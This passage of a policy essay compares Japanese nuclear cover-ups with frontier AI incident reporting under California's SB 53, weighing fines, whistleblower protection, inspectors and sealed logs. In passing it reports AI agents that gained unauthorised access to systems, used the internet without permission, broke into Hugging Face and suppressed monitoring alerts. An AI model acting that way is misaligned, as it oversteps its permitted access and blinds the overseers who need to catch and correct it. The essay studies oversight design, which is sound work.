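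A share sale raises the cost of reporting further, because the company sells a large block of shares at one price on one day, about $81 billion worth in Anthropic's case. Yet Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and the shares still sold above the planned range. That is encouraging, but the incidents had been public for weeks, so the price doesn't show how investors would have reacted to a new one. A developer probably loses less by reporting an ordinary incident than PNC did, but it may have more reason to delay just before a share sale or a major release.

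California's Office of Emergency Services has an advantage over the STA because it does not promote the industry that reports to it, but its powers are weaker. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The office also needs people who understand frontier models, and there are few of them. The report by Ziosi and colleagues lists a writer who now works at the office, another who is now at Anthropic and an adviser who is now at OpenAI. These moves don't suggest leniency, but Japan's experience with a PNC employee reviewing JCO's licence is a good reason for California to set conflict-of-interest rules early.

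AI staff can leave and speak out more easily than most employees of a Japanese power company could. In its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it could lose people who felt it was not living up to its safety mission, so a developer that covered up an incident could lose the staff it most needs. The sale also gives employees a reason to keep quiet, because many of them own stock that a scandal would devalue.

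AI incidents may also have fewer human witnesses in future. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day, and describes a process in which developers delegate research to agents until no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises it. Somebody at Shika-1 knew about the chain reaction for eight years, but if agents run a test and other agents check it, there may be no employee who knows about an incident and could disclose it.

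### A $1 million fine against $33 billion in revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). At that rate, it takes in SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million in about twelve minutes. Anthropic is a useful example because it is the first company devoted mainly to frontier models to list its shares, so its accounts are public. Nothing suggests that it has hidden a reportable incident.

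The earlier calculation compared the cost of an honest report, R, with the extra penalty for being caught lying, F. Concealment is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below R / (R + F). The table sets F at $1 million. Nobody knows what an honest report would cost Anthropic, so the values of R are invented, apart from the arithmetic on its share sale. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million shares itself, so each $1 drop in the share price would have cost it $956 million.

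| Assumed cost of an honest report | Concealment is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below | Penalty needed if one cover-up in three comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| $33.2 million (0.1% of the nine months' revenue) | 97.1% | $66.4 million |
| $332 million (1%) | 99.7% | $664 million |
| $956 million ($1 off the share price) | 99.9% | $1.9 billion |
| $3.32 billion (10%) | 99.97% | $6.64 billion |

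Even in the mildest row, the fine would have to be about 66 times larger to deter a developer that considered only money and expected one in three cover-ups to be discovered. A maximum of 3% of revenue, like Europe's, would be $996 million on the nine-month figure, which would be enough for the first two rows but not for the others.

SB 53's maximum fine applies to each violation, and the California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists several kinds, including unlawful statements and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Ten violations would raise F to $10 million, but this lowers the threshold in the second row only from 99.7% to 97.1%. The calculation also assumes the law covers the incident and the state can fine the developer. California said the Hugging Face hack was not reportable, and it cannot fine smaller developers for failing to report.

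The model's largest omission is the consequences of lying that fall outside the statute. Customers might leave a company that had lied, investors might sue over a prospectus that left out a serious incident, and the attorney general could use older laws, as Bonta has against OpenAI. If Anthropic expected a lie, once exposed, to cost it a further 2% of the nine months' revenue, F would be about $664 million, and concealing a $332 million problem would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were below one in three. The company's guess about how others would react therefore matters several hundred times more than the fine. PNC's managers seem to have misjudged those reactions at Monju. The model also leaves out conscience, which may well decide many cases, but a law should not depend on it.

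### Objections to the comparison

Japan's cover-ups hold lessons for Silicon Valley even if a particularly Japanese deference to superiors and fear of public embarrassment contributed to them, because American companies have concealed problems too. Cruise and Davis-Besse are two examples. Wei and Heim add an older one, in which carmakers under investigation by NHTSA denied that defects existed and gave the agency misleading answers. One denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled its cars for it. Researchers picked these cases because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show that American companies conceal as often as Japanese ones did. The Japanese features most relevant to California are institutional, such as weak fines, few inspections and a regulator that took silence as a good sign.

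A harder objection is that AI developers have disclosed a good deal without being required to. OpenAI published the hospital download and the cryptocurrency payment when nobody else had found them, and PNC never volunteered anything comparable. OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that this request came eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws forcing AI firms to disclose such hacks.

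Voluntary disclosure is useful, but it depends on who runs the company and what else is happening at the time. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind in November 2025. OpenAI had described one, with special protocols for AI safety incidents and thresholds for escalating them within the company. Seven months later, on 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, but the test continued. OpenAI's description may have been accurate when written, but outsiders could not check whether the arrangements worked before they failed.

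Voluntary schemes also fail when companies decline to join. American railways copied the airline programme that NASA runs, and NASA received their reports too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI will do better, because developers compete hard, guard their technical data, and have virtually no unions of the kind that help run some aviation programmes. They also cite evidence that mandatory reporting can help. American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because the companies became more careful. A benefit of that kind cannot be measured from Japan's record.

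The most troubling objection is that a strict reporting duty may discourage companies from looking for problems. An operator that never finds a problem has nothing to report and no need to lie. OpenAI widened its monitoring after July and found old incidents, some of which it then had to explain to the public. A developer with poorer monitoring would have had less to explain that autumn. Arnold and Llerena raised the same worry about risk assessments with no minimum standard.

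Legislators can reduce this problem by making monitoring compulsory. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to watch models in training for potential serious incidents. A law could also start the reporting deadline when a competent developer would have noticed an event, even if the actual developer noticed it later. Neither measure would solve the problem completely. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, and a law cannot easily require employees to look for problems on their own initiative.

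### Which new rules would have helped

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report before harm occurs. Their test is whether the information would change how the government or the public understands the risks, for instance because an event was unexpected or exposed a security failure. Theft of a model or loss of control would qualify even if nobody was hurt. The case for this is strong because harmless events are much more common than harmful ones. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, so a law that required reports only after an injury would miss most of the evidence.

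Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's agents when they first used the internet without permission in late May, if the team that noticed had passed the information on. It would not have changed PNC's conduct after the 1997 waste plant fire, because PNC already had to report the fire and sent in a false report. OpenAI's proposed amendment is narrower and concerns conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not the unauthorised internet use in May or agents suppressing monitoring alerts inside OpenAI.

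Covering unreleased models matters because this year's real-world incidents all originated in internal use and involved all the leading companies, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. A clear European rule on unreleased models would have removed one of OpenAI's possible reasons for not reporting the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. The same rule would not have made the hack reportable in California, where SB 53 already applies to internal use, because it did not meet the reporting threshold.

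Requiring periodic reports would have been the most useful rule against JCO. If JCO had been required to describe its working methods to the STA every three months, it would have had to disclose the steel buckets or lie about them in writing some 26 times between January 1993 and the accident. Arnold and Llerena also favor periodic reports because they separate the assessment from the rush to release a product, an argument they credit to METR. But regular filing did not help at Hamaoka, where Chubu Electric spent years submitting earthquake data to the regulator that it had manipulated. SB 53's quarterly summaries have the same weakness, since the state has no independent way to check them.

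That is why several proposals give outsiders a right of access. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face hack worked within dates set by OpenAI, and their study did not cover how OpenAI's staff responded. With a legal right of access, they could have asked why the test continued after 27 June. A possible model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate anyone. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to take part because it is not a regulator. However, such investigations begin only after an event, and at JCO there was none to investigate until the accident that fatally injured two workers.

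A power to inspect could, in principle, fill that gap. A bill introduced in California on 7 December, AB 1, would add "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work within the company, and strengthen enforcement of SB 53, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post that strongly endorses the bill. An inspector stationed at JCO would very likely have seen the buckets, which the STA's occasional patrols missed because the building was idle. But Davis-Besse's resident inspectors saw rust clogging the filters and did not connect it to the reactor lid. AI evaluators would have an advantage over them, since they could read a model's records on any day without waiting for a refuelling shutdown. They would still need considerable skill, since OpenAI's own security leaders did not grasp how the agents were communicating in early July.

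Protected channels for staff would have helped the contractor who wrote to the Japanese government about cracks at TEPCO's plants. The law left it unclear whether contractors were protected, and officials gave TEPCO the informant's name. California has removed contractors from SB 53's protection, so it risks repeating Japan's mistake of leaving their legal protection unclear. Restoring that protection would add little burden, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended clear protections for whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

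Protecting whistleblowers does not guarantee that they will come forward. Japan began allowing nuclear workers to report violations at the end of 1999, but the Shika-1 chain reaction stayed secret until 2007. Wei and Heim note that people fear reprisals even in anonymous reporting systems. Full anonymity also makes a report harder to follow up. A state that receives tips about AI will need someone who can keep talking to the informant without exposing them, which MITI did not manage.

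Companies might also report more if reporting reduced their punishment. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection, or credit for good faith, for firms that disclose near misses. Such an offer could have changed Cruise's second report on the San Francisco crash, which needed only one more sentence to be accurate. It would have done little at Monju, because the STA could not have waived most of the consequences of disclosure.

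In California, a discount on the fine would currently be almost worthless because it could save a company at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers would have to raise the maximum fine before offering the discount. They would also have to decide whether the discount binds the attorney general, who is suing OpenAI under laws unrelated to SB 53. The discount should probably not apply to victims' claims, since a company that reports promptly has still caused the damage.

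### Burden, secrecy and security

More reports mean more work for developers and can overwhelm regulators. Automated monitors produce many alerts, and staff have to sort the real ones from the false ones. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low overloads a system with reports of little use, and they suggest that a developer could send a short notice soon after discovering an incident and add the findings later. Arnold and Llerena would allow more relaxed deadlines for many events, including hacks like the one at Hugging Face, so that staff can deal with the problem first. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

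If the first notice is short, the objection that reporting is too burdensome is fairly weak. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software within a day, while it was still dealing with the agents, so sending a few lines to the state would have added little work. But the notice needs a compulsory follow-up. Cruise's mistake was to repeat a first report that some people in the company knew was incomplete.

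The need for secrecy is a better reason for caution. A full account of how a model escaped could help another model do the same, and a state office holding many such accounts would attract thieves. Wei and Heim distinguish security flaws, which are dangerous to publicise, from safety hazards, which other companies must hear about to learn from them. An AI incident can easily involve both. The sensible compromise is to give the details to the authority in confidence, warn the companies at risk, and publish a description once the developer has fixed the flaw. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict how far a state can share what it learns about internal use, and object that national security information does little good inside a state agency with limited authority.

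The public still needs to know that the system is working. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates governments partly on whether their rules explicitly cover near misses and whether they have published official records of specific incidents they received or handled. California's first yearly summary may fail the second test because it will combine and anonymise the reports. If it lists no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had none or had some that the law did not require them to report.

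None of these arguments justifies leaving the detailed records with the developer alone. The Tsuruga-2 and Hamaoka cases showed that a regulator is much better able to catch altered evidence when it holds its own copy. The state or a trusted third party could hold sealed copies of a developer's logs and open them only after an incident. This would keep most secrets safe and still let an investigator compare the developer's records with the copies.
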